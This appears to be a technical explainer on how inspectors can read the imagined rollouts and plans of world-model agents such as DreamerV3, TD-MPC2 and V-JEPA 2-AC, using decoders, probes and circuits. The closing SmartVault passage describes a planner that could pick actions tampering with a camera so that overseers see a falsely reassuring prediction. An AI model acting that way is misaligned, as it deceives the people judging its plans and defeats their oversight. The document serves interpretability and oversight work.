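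Such a log can show what kinds of futures shaped the policy. If the robot never imagined a person in an aisle, its caution at the junction can't come from practising that situation. A log can also reveal model exploitation, such as many high-scoring rollouts in which the robot passes through a shelf. But it can't be used to identify the rollout that caused a particular action, because the effects of more than a billion rollouts are mixed together in the actor's weights.

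Generating rollouts afterwards takes far fewer resources. The inspector loads the saved h and z, runs the model and the current actor forward, and repeats this many times. She can also force the first action, so that half the rollouts go ahead and half turn. Suppose the average return is 6.0 for going ahead and 7.5 for turning. If the robot turned, its choice matches its world model's predictions. If it went ahead, either the actor's policy doesn't match those predictions or a random draw produced the action. The logged probabilities can help distinguish these two cases.

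She needs many rollouts. If each rollout down the short aisle has a 3% chance of contact, 20 rollouts have a 54% chance of including no contact, and 100 still have a 5% chance. She also needs the saved latent state, because h depends on everything since the start of the episode and can't be rebuilt from a single camera image.

These new rollouts are predictions of the agent's behaviour, not a record of its deliberation, because the robot never ran them. They may also differ from the rollouts that trained it, since DreamerV3 trains its world model and actor at the same time. If the actor learned a bad habit from an error in the world model that training later corrected, rollouts from the final model won't show where the habit came from.

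### TD-MPC2: searching at every step

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has a similar set of networks but searches each time it acts. It is designed for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It has an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward network, a value network and a policy, but no decoder. Its loss combines errors in reward and value with the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoded one, so an inspector can compare those two vectors directly.

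At each decision, TD-MPC2 goes through these steps:

1. It draws many short sequences of actions from a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread for every step. The policy contributes some sequences too.
2. It runs each sequence through the dynamics model and scores it by adding up the predicted rewards and the value of the last state, discounted as in the scoring formula for the warehouse robot.
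3. It moves the mean and spread towards the sequences that scored well, and repeats the process a fixed number of times.
4. It draws the first action from the final distribution, carries it out and discards the rest. The next search starts from the same solution shifted by one step.

Here a plan does exist at the moment of action, and engineers can log it as they would MuZero's tree. They should save the final distribution as well as the sequences, because the executed action is a new draw and may not occur in any sequence that the planner scored. Averaging good plans can also produce a bad one. If the robot can pass a person on the left or on the right, the mean of two good swerves is a path straight toward the person. Further rounds of scoring may correct this, and a log of every round would show whether they did. To rerun a search, an inspector also needs the previous solution, because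 the search started from it.

Hansen and colleagues predict rewards and values on a logarithmic scale. An inspector should check whether the implementation averages before converting back to the original scale, because that order would shrink rare penalties, as it did in MuZero.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks and report that it outperformed DreamerV3 in all four task groups, though the two were comparable on 10 tasks with camera images. They also warn that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot without further safety checks could end in catastrophic failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents with latent world models.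 *DreamerNav*, a paper on a robot navigation system, names both as leading approaches. So an inspector can't tell from the description "uses a latent world model" whether to expect a plan in the log.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) replaces the recurrent model with transformers and learns without acting in the world. It has two billion parameters. A *tokenizer*, made up of an encoder and a decoder, compresses video frames into vectors. The dynamics model predicts each new frame from the preceding frames and actions, starting with random noise and refining it in four passes.

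Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. It first learns to predict recorded video, then to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards for a given task. Finally, it improves its policy through reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour.

The transformer stays frozen in that last phase, while small policy and value networks on top of it continue to learn. The finished agent therefore contains the same world model that produced the training rollouts, which removes one of the difficulties with DreamerV3. Engineers who kept copies of the small networks, the starting points and the random seeds could recreate those rollouts later. Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole transformer gives slightly better results but takes more computation, and an agent trained that way would lose this advantage.

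They also took precautions against optimistic predictions. Information flows from the world model to the parts of the network that process the task, but not back, so the task affects the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model might predict that a tree will fall because the task is to chop it down. They trained the dynamics on ordinary recordings and left out the extra ones they had selected because the player succeeded.

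A change in the learning rule matters more for safety. Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether a return was above or below the estimated value, not how far. In the warehouse example, a rollout with contact that fell 92.9 points below the estimate would weigh no more than a rollout that fell 0.1 below it. The value estimate still reflects the size of the penalty, but an inspector can't assume that a penalty of 100 makes the policy avoid contact more strongly than a penalty of 10.

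For the Minecraft test, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, it obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, obtained the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4's diamond rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 practised in the game itself, had simplified crafting commands and played 30-minute episodes.

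During the test, Dreamer 4 also received a fixed sequence of task prompts that led it through the intermediate goals towards the diamond. The engineers chose the order of those goals, which is the part of the plan that a person can read most easily.

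## Finding the plan in a goal-matching agent: joint-embedding predictive architectures

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) is a world model that learns by predicting the latent state of the next observation, without reconstructing the observation itself. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the architecture in 2022. Most agents built on a JEPA have no reward. They receive an image of the desired result and search for actions whose imagined outcome is close to it in latent space. An inspector can easily see such an agent's goal, but its score, the latent distance to that goal, is much harder to interpret than a reward.

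### Predicting a representation instead of a picture

Dreamer's reconstruction loss pushes its world model to account for everything the camera sees. In the warehouse, that includes the flicker of a lamp and the scratches on the floor, which don't help the robot drive. A JEPA encodes both the current image and the next one, and its dynamics model, called the *predictor*, has to predict the second vector from the first. If the encoder leaves the lamp out of both vectors, the predictor doesn't have to forecast it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree. A model that predicts pixels has to place every leaf, while a JEPA can ignore the leaves and follow a moving object.

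The same freedom could let the encoder discard something important. If people step out from behind shelves at unpredictable moments, an encoder that barely registers them makes prediction easier. An encoder can also keep too much irrelevant detail. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which JEPAs favoured distractions that persist from frame to frame.

### Why the encoder can collapse

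The basic loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded one:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder supplies the target as well as the input, so training can lower the loss by changing the target. If the encoder shrinks all its vectors by a factor of 10 and the predictor shrinks its output to match, the loss falls by a factor of 100, although the predictions are no better. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the loss is zero. This failure is called *representation collapse*, and it makes planning impossible because every imagined future lies at distance zero from every goal. TD-MPC2 has a similar loss term, but it also has to predict rewards and values, which it can't do from identical vectors.

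One remedy is to compute the targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. In V-JEPA 2, the copy's weights are a running average of the main encoder's weights, and training never adjusts the copy directly to reduce the loss. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the theory behind it is limited and that the procedure does not in general minimize any well-defined objective. A simpler remedy is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images, as the agent DINO-WM does.

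Other methods add a penalty for vectors that are too alike. For each coordinate of the latent state, the agent PLDM adds roughly

max(0, 1 − standard deviation across the batch)

to the loss. A collapsed encoder has a standard deviation of 0 and pays the full penalty of 1 on every coordinate. Another term keeps the coordinates from duplicating one another. The complete loss has seven terms, and engineers have to tune six weights to balance them.

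Maes and colleagues trained their agent, LeWorldModel, with a loss that has only two terms, the prediction loss and 0.1 times a penalty named SIGReg. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and compares the values along each direction with a standard bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that if the values match that curve in every possible direction, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian.

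Fu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with and without SIGReg on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Simple probes explained 95% of the variation in the block's state when the model was trained with SIGReg and none when it was trained without it.

All these methods keep the vectors for different situations apart, but none specifies which differences matter. A separate question is under what conditions the vectors recover the true state of the world.

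### From a goal image to an action

To plan, the agent encodes the present image as z₁ and the goal image as z_g. It then looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that minimize

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the last state of the imagined rollout. (V-JEPA 2's planner adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones.) Most of these agents search with the *cross-entropy method*, which resembles TD-MPC2's search without the reward, value and policy networks. After each round of rollouts, it refits its sampling distribution to the few action sequences that end nearest the goal.

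For a case small enough to work by hand, let the latent state be a single number. The present image encodes to 0 and the goal image to 2.0. The predictor has learned that each action adds its own size to the state, and the robot plans two actions. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both actions and draws six candidates:

| Candidate | First action | Second action | Imagined final state | Squared distance to goal |
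|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.24 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| E | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 10.89 |
| F | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.69 |

Suppose the search keeps the best two, B and D. Their first actions average 1.0 and their second actions 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. The search draws the next batch from this narrower distribution. Its mean leads to an imagined state of 1.9, at a squared distance of 0.01 from the goal.

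If the search stopped here, the robot would carry out the first action, 1.0, then take a new picture and search again from there. Carrying out only the start of a plan before replanning is called *model-predictive control*. It limits the effect of prediction errors, which accumulate over long rollouts.

The plan (1.0, 0.9) is not in the table. V-JEPA 2's planner also returns the mean of its final distribution so, as with TD-MPC2, it may never have scored the actions the robot takes. An inspector should therefore run the returned plan through the predictor herself. The search may also have missed the best plan. Maes and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and that it struggles when each action has many components.

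The score also leaves out everything that happens on the way. The sequence (3.0, −1.0) ends exactly at 2.0 and would score better than every candidate in the table, even if a person were standing at 3.0. LeCun proposes making such agents safe by adding further terms to the objective.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained their system in two stages. First, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of each clip. This stage used no action data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. These recordings included both successes and failures, and had no rewards or task labels. The resulting world model is V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned").

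They tested it on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with a single camera and photographs of the goal. The comparison model, Octo, learned by imitation to go from images to actions without a world model. These are the average success rates, with 10 trials per task in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
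| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Octo on most tasks is large enough to take seriously despite the small number of trials. But the success rates don't rank the skills by difficulty, since the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the first requires grasping.

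Planning in latent space was also much faster than planning with video. On one graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, evaluating 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. Cosmos, a video-generating model that Assran and colleagues adapted to the same robot data, took 4 minutes with only 80 candidates per round. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions therefore needs about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier report of robot control with Cosmos, so more tuning might improve its results.

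In this comparison, both planners looked only one action ahead. Engineers had limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were unusual in the training data. An inspector who recovered the imagined rollout would find one short movement of the gripper. The longer plan came from people, who supplied three photographs for each pick-and-place task, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The agent pursued the first goal for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching on schedule whether or not it had reached the current goal.

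Assran and colleagues also plotted the distance to the goal for a grid of possible movements. In their example, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the distance was smallest at about 5 cm in the same direction, so the best-scoring movement was too short. An inspector can use a plot like this to see which actions score best without decoding any latent states.

She should also check the camera's position. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point, often without seeing the robot's base, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. A test with the camera in one place may be a poor guide to how the same robot behaves after the camera is moved.

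### Learning from scratch: LeWorldModel and LeWAM

LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters and latent states of 192 numbers. It learns its encoder and predictor together from recorded images and actions, in a few hours on one graphics card. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. Its success rate on Push-T was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, finishing a plan in less than a second. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

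LeWorldModel did worse than both rival models on the simplest task, in which a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is the cause, because it spreads the latent states over many dimensions when the task has only two. Probes recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel as accurately as from PLDM, so missing position information doesn't explain the poor result, and an inspector can get an accurate readout from an agent that plans badly.

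Each LeWorldModel plan covers 25 time steps, and in these tests the agent carried out all of them before it looked again. This matters for safety because if a person had walked into view after the first step, the remaining 24 actions would have stayed the same.

LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues presented in October 2026, trains a policy together with the world model. The two share an encoder, and the policy learns to turn random noise into action sequences like those in the recordings. To plan, LeWAM draws candidates from this policy rather than from a broad bell curve. It then improves each one by *gradient descent*, calculating how a small change in each action would alter the imagined distance to the goal and adjusting the actions to reduce it. It carries out the first five actions of the best candidate and plans again.

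On tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects, success rose from 28.6% with LeWorldModel to 89.7% with LeWAM. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. Planning was about 32 times faster. These results are all from simulation. Fu and colleagues also tested LeWAM on a physical robot, where it completed 30 of 90 trials, but in those trials the policy acted without planning.

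An inspector first has to find out which of these two modes was running. When LeWAM does plan, she should look at the candidates before and after refinement. A small penalty keeps the refined plans near the policy's suggestions, so the search will probably leave out options that are missing from the recordings. Gradient descent also risks model exploitation, since it changes the actions in whatever direction lowers the predicted distance, even when the prediction is wrong.

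### What an inspector can read

The goal is a photograph, the candidate actions are ordinary commands, and each candidate has a predicted distance to the goal. In V-JEPA 2-AC, an action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. An inspector can list the rejected movements next to the chosen one and see how much farther from the goal each was predicted to end. As with Dreamer, she can also compare predicted latent states with encoded ones.

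Saving every predicted latent state is practical for the small LeWorldModel but not for the much larger V-JEPA 2-AC. With the Push-T settings, LeWorldModel scores 9,000 action sequences per plan and predicts 45,000 latent states, which take up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. Each of V-JEPA 2-AC's latent states has 360,448 numbers, so the states predicted for the 8,000 candidates for a single action would take up almost 6 gigabytes. Engineers can instead save the camera image, the arm's position, the goal and the candidate actions, and recompute the rest with the same weights.

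A JEPA planner predicts future states as abstract vectors, without producing images of them. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers on world models, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) contrast these vectors with the frames of video-generating models, which a person can look at directly. They also found that only 6 of 163 implemented systems, most of them not JEPAs, let a user query the state of individual objects or physical parameters while the model was running. Engineers can train a decoder afterwards to turn a JEPA's vectors into images, as Maes and colleagues did.

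Even the goal may become harder to read as plans get longer. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), LeCun and four co-authors presented H-JEPA, a hierarchy of JEPAs, on 5 October 2026. The upper level predicts further ahead and aims at the final goal, and its predictions become the sub-goals of the level below. People chose photographs as V-JEPA 2-AC's sub-goals, but H-JEPA's are latent states predicted by the model, so an inspector would need a readout to learn the lower level's sub-goal.

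### What the distance measures

Two situations can be close in latent space even when the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. If the warehouse robot is on one side of a shelf and its goal is on the other, the two camera views may look alike although the robot has to drive around the shelf. A planner that only reduces latent distance may stop at the shelf, because every route around it leads away from the goal at first. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) call this a local minima problem in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. They trained the encoder so that distance reflects how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal. In their best version, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. In a room divided by a wall, with the agent taking small steps, the success rate rose from 55% with an ordinary JEPA to 71%. In mazes it rose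 from 54% to 63%. The researchers expect the learned distances to be less reliable between situations that are far apart.

Even a distance that exactly matched the number of steps to the goal could leave out what people care about. Suppose one plan leaves the parcel 10 cm from its mark with nobody nearby, and another puts it exactly on the mark but with its edge on a worker's foot. If touching the foot changes the latent state less than the 10 cm error does, the planner chooses the second plan. If the agent had a reward function, the inspector could look up the penalty for touching a person. A goal-matching agent has no such penalty, so the relative importance of the foot and the 10 cm depends on how the encoder happened to arrange its vectors.

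The goal photograph also includes details that nobody meant to be part of the goal. If someone took it in the morning with a trolley beside the shelf, the light and the trolley can both affect the distance. An inspector can roughly gauge these effects by encoding pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as the presence of a person, and comparing the distances.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company. Sacra's *AMI Labs*, an investment profile, describes the company's product as AI systems that learn abstract representations of real-world sensor data and use them for prediction, reasoning, planning and safe control. Alex LeBrun is the chief executive. In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in seed funding, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion,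 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures.

The company is betting that language models are not the route to machines that can act in the physical world. LeCun told a conference in July that he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). JEPAs also have problems, and Tech Times wrote in June that preprints from LeCun's own circle had found current models brittle.

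ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (September 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as the main example of a developer that reveals little about its progress. An inspector therefore can't learn what an AMI system contains from research papers on JEPAs. She would need the company to disclose how the encoder was trained, what the planning objective is and where the goals come from.

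## Turning an imagined rollout into something a person can read

Engineers who recover an agent's simulated futures get thousands of vectors. An inspector has time for only a few of them, and can't interpret any until a readout turns it into a picture, a number or a label. What she learns therefore depends on which imagined states someone selects for her and on how the readout converts them.

### Choosing which futures to show

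Suppose the warehouse robot plans by sampling, as TD-MPC2 and most JEPA planners do. In each of 10 search rounds, it draws 300 candidate sequences of 15 actions, so one decision produces 300 × 15 × 10 = 45,000 imagined states. At one decoded picture per second, an inspector would need 12.5 hours to see them all.

Published planners vary widely in how many states they imagine. LeWorldModel's planner reaches the same total on Push-T, but *Two Actions from One State* (2026) runs it for 10 rounds instead of 30 on two other tasks, which makes 15,000 states. In one of their walled rooms, Destrade and colleagues draw 2,000 sequences of 96 steps, or 192,000 states. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) scores 120 candidates once over eight steps in a navigation test, or 960 states. Fu and colleagues, who refine plans by gradient descent, found no consistent benefit on Push-T from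 using more than eight candidates. Eight candidates with five updates each make 48 versions of a plan, counting the originals, which is few enough for a person to review them all.

An inspector who wants to know why the robot preferred its chosen plan should also ask for the best plan that does something different, such as entering the other aisle, even if the planner drew it in the first round and then dropped it. The chosen plan reveals little on its own, and the plan with the second-highest score is usually no help. Sampling planners concentrate on good candidates, so after ten rounds the runner-up is likely to be the same drive down the same aisle with slightly different steering. In MuZero's tree, the equivalent of the best different plan is the second most visited action at the root.

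She also needs to see the branches with the worst predicted outcomes, but the planner's score is a poor way to find them. In a sampling planner, the lowest scores mostly belong to aimless movements from the first round. In a goal-matching planner that scores only the last imagined state, such as the one in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a rollout that hits a person on the way can have one of the best scores. Engineers can instead use a probe that takes little compute to estimate the distance to the nearest person in all 45,000 states, then decode the rollouts in which that distance gets smallest. If the world model samples its futures, as Dreamer's does, they should also run the chosen plan through the model many times and show her the worst results.

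A workable selection might contain the chosen plan, the best plan that differs from it, the three rollouts that come closest to a person, and five rollouts drawn at random. These ten rollouts make 150 pictures, which take two and a half minutes to view at one second each. The random rollouts may show problems that the other selection rules miss because their designers didn't expect them.

### Four kinds of readout

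| Readout | What engineers need | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained with the agent | A decision to include it before training | It changes the agent's latent states | Small objects and anything outside the camera's view |
| Decoder trained afterwards | The finished agent and recorded observations | One more training run | The same, plus whatever the encoder discarded |
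| Probe | Recordings labelled with the true quantity | Labels for every quantity | Anything nobody thought to ask about |
| Sparse features or circuits | Many latent states, or a task on which to test parts of the network | A person's time to interpret the result | Information that doesn't separate into neat parts |

An inspector will usually want more than one way to read a rollout. A probe can search thousands of states for a known danger, and a decoded picture can reveal a problem that nobody wrote a probe for.

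### Pictures from inside MuZero

Guei and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (in which a player wins by getting five stones in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added two terms to MuZero's usual loss:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_d + λ_c L_c

The decoder loss, L_d, compares the true observations with pictures decoded from the encoded state and from the five predicted states that follow it. The consistency loss, L_c, compares each predicted state with the encoded one. The two λ's set how much each term counts.

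For the board games, Guei and colleagues set λ_d to 1. They set λ_c to 0 because the consistency loss made almost no difference to the pictures in their tests on Go. Atari was harder and needed a λ_d of 25 and a λ_c of 1. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when λ_d was 15 or less. When λ_d was large, sudden jumps in the decoder loss sometimes damaged both the pictures and the play, so they had to limit the size of the decoder's updates.

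They then compared each agent with one trained without a decoder:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The decoder seems to have had little effect on playing strength. When the researchers varied the two weights in Go, the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. But the extra losses shape the agent's latent states, so the decoded pictures are only indirect evidence about a MuZero trained without those losses.

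The decoder worked best on familiar situations. For positions from late in training, it placed the stones correctly and mostly got the outlines of Atari objects right. For positions from early in training, which the finished network no longer encountered, it drew blurry stones where there were none and left out bricks, ghosts and balls.

The pictures also got worse as the dynamics network predicted further past the last real observation. In the board games, they stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects degraded most, and the pictures no longer matched the real game once a rollout went much beyond the five steps MuZero trains on.

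Guei and colleagues also decoded a Gomoku search tree node by node. The pictures matched the true board where the moves were possible. They were blurry for impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, or a white row of five completed after Black had already won. An inspector can treat blur as a sign that a position is unlike those the model was trained on, but she can't conclude that the predicted value is wrong. The value still favoured Black after White's late row of five. When the researchers continued 500 games for 100 imagined moves past the end, the values stayed accurate for about the first ten moves.

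MuZero may play well despite poor predictions because its search averages many values. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined states were much more accurate than single values because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging didn't help because the errors were consistently in one direction, but they stayed small. The mathematical argument for this explanation also assumes that errors cancel, so it doesn't cover a model that consistently overestimates a plan's value.

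Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already got the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because prediction errors had built up. The networks were small and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so scores may start to fall at a different search size in a full-sized agent.

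### Adding a decoder afterwards

Engineers can also train a decoder after the agent is finished, which leaves the agent unchanged. This is the usual way to get pictures from a JEPA. Some newer versions of Dreamer also need a decoder added afterwards because they are trained without reconstruction. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two of these, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, and Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents a third, Dreamer-CDP.

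*H-JEPA* (2026), the paper on the hierarchical planner, describes a typical method. The researchers freeze the world model, encode a separate set of recorded frames and train a small transformer to reconstruct each frame from its latent state. For a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube, they trained the transformer on 250,000 recorded steps for 25 passes.

If the decoded picture is blurry, the encoder may have discarded the detail, the dynamics model may have predicted badly, or the decoder may be too weak. Assran and colleagues made a comparison that helps separate these causes. For a recording of V-JEPA 2-AC's robot arm, they lined up the real frames, pictures decoded from the encoded frames, and pictures decoded from a rollout with the same actions. The backgrounds were blurry even in the pictures decoded from real frames, which they attribute partly to a weak decoder. Only the rollout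 pictures showed the cup slightly too low at the end, so that error probably came from the prediction. The decoder could also have caused it if it was trained only on encoded frames and decoded predicted states badly.

Part of a decoded picture may not come from the imagined state. *CAPE* (2026) presents another planner of this kind, whose decoder also receives features of the current camera frame. If the robot used such a decoder, the shelves and floor in a picture of the future might be copied from the current frame. Engineers can check by keeping the same camera frame and swapping in an imagined state from another rollout. Anything in the picture that depends on the imagined state should then change.

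### Probes for named quantities

A probe takes little compute to run, but training it requires the correct values of the quantity it predicts. These are easy to get in a simulator. For the cube task, *H-JEPA* trains probes for the cube's position and orientation, the gripper's position, and the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. In a real warehouse, engineers would need something like tracking tags to obtain the true distance to each worker.

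Accuracy figures for probes need a baseline. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), a constant guess scored 80.8% on a test of whether a model remembered where a maze's walls were. If a person is in the short aisle 3% of the time, a probe that always answers "nobody" is right 97% of the time, so the inspector should ask how often the probe detects a person when one is there.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compares each probe with a control trained on shuffled answers. It tests DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. In most conditions, the probe's error for positions was 0% to 7% of the control's. Velocities were harder to read, at 3% to 22%, especially when the agents learned from images. A probe may therefore locate a worker accurately but misjudge how fast she is walking.

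They also showed that probes can miss a broken dynamics model. When they added noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect model, probes still read each encoded state correctly, but the agent performed worse. A rollout's accuracy therefore needs a separate test.

A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of two kinds of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. In one test, the probes had to distinguish videos of possible events from matched videos of impossible ones, such as an object suddenly disappearing. On V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output.

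In videos of a simulated rolling ball, Joseph and colleagues could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its heading only from about the same point, a third of the way through the layers. When they suppressed the encoder's comparisons between nearby parts of the video in the layers around that point, the share of variation in heading that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed. This is good evidence that the encoder computes motion there. But V-JEPA 2-AC plans with the encoder's output, where information that a probe finds in a middle layer may be harder to read or missing. An inspector should therefore ask for probes on the latent states that enter the rollout.

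The encoder also spreads the heading across many axes of the vector. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read the heading, removed the axis it used, trained another probe, and so on. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 axes before the heading was unreadable, and up to 80 near the output. Changing the vector along one axis left the decoded heading more than 80° from the intended one, while changing all the axes together brought it within half a degree. This test measured only the decoded heading, not a robot's behavior. The axes for heading also overlapped very little with those for possible and impossible events, so a probe that reads the heading well doesn't show that the encoder uses the heading to tell possible events from impossible ones.

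Simpler systems may be easier to read. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examines two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes read the positions of objects and the score almost as well as more complex probes. Shifting the internal vectors along a probe's axis also changed the models' predictions correspondingly. A warehouse robot's world model could resemble either case, so engineers have to test it.

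### Sparse features and circuits

Engineers must decide in advance what a probe should look for. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by learning to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few active features from a long list. A person then looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and tries to name it. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes training a sparse autoencoder on a single layer of a JEPA's encoder, then holding chosen features at set values to edit the arm's position. Naming features takes time, and one feature may combine several things that people would consider separate.

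Another approach is to look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can do a particular job by itself. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) searched for the circuits that DreamerV3 uses to store and act on memories. Some of them kept the agent's full performance on a task with as little as 0.16% of its parameters. Edits guided by the circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

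A circuit could help at the junction, where the robot may have to remember a worker it can no longer see, by narrowing down where in Dreamer's recurrent memory to look. The edits are stronger evidence than a probe's reading, because they changed what the agent did. But a circuit is still a set of unlabelled numbers. Engineers also find it by testing performance on a particular task, so a circuit that suffices for routine deliveries may leave out the part of the network that matters when someone falls.

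### How a clear picture can mislead

A decoder can draw a sharp picture of an empty aisle even when the latent state contains no information about whether a person is there. Suppose one in every 1,000 training images of the aisle shows a person, and the encoder discards all information about people. A decoder trained to minimize squared pixel error will then draw the average of the possible images, which is 99.9% empty floor and 0.1% person. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the person changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of one level, so the aisle looks empty and the picture looks sharp. If half the images had shown a person, the inspector would see a faint, see-through person and know that something was wrong. She can therefore use blur to detect missing information only when the missing thing is common in the training images. Engineers can test for this problem by encoding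 real images with a person in the aisle and checking whether the person still appears after decoding.

The decoder may also leave out something that the value network uses. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball even from the encoded state of the current screen. An agent that averages 359 points almost certainly tracks the ball, so the ball's position was probably in the latent state. The ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out hardly increases the decoder's loss. An inspector can look for such gaps by searching the log for imagined states with nearly identical pictures but very different values. If two pictures show the same empty aisle but their values are 8.5 and 5.0, the value network is responding to something the decoder doesn't draw.

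Even a perfect decoder shows only what the camera would see. If a worker has stepped behind a shelf, an accurate picture of the next second shows only the shelf, though the robot's memory may still represent her.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more serious version of this problem. In its example, the SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A learned model receives the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The predicted video might look fine both for a sequence that stops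 a thief and for one that lets the thief take the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it on its pedestal.

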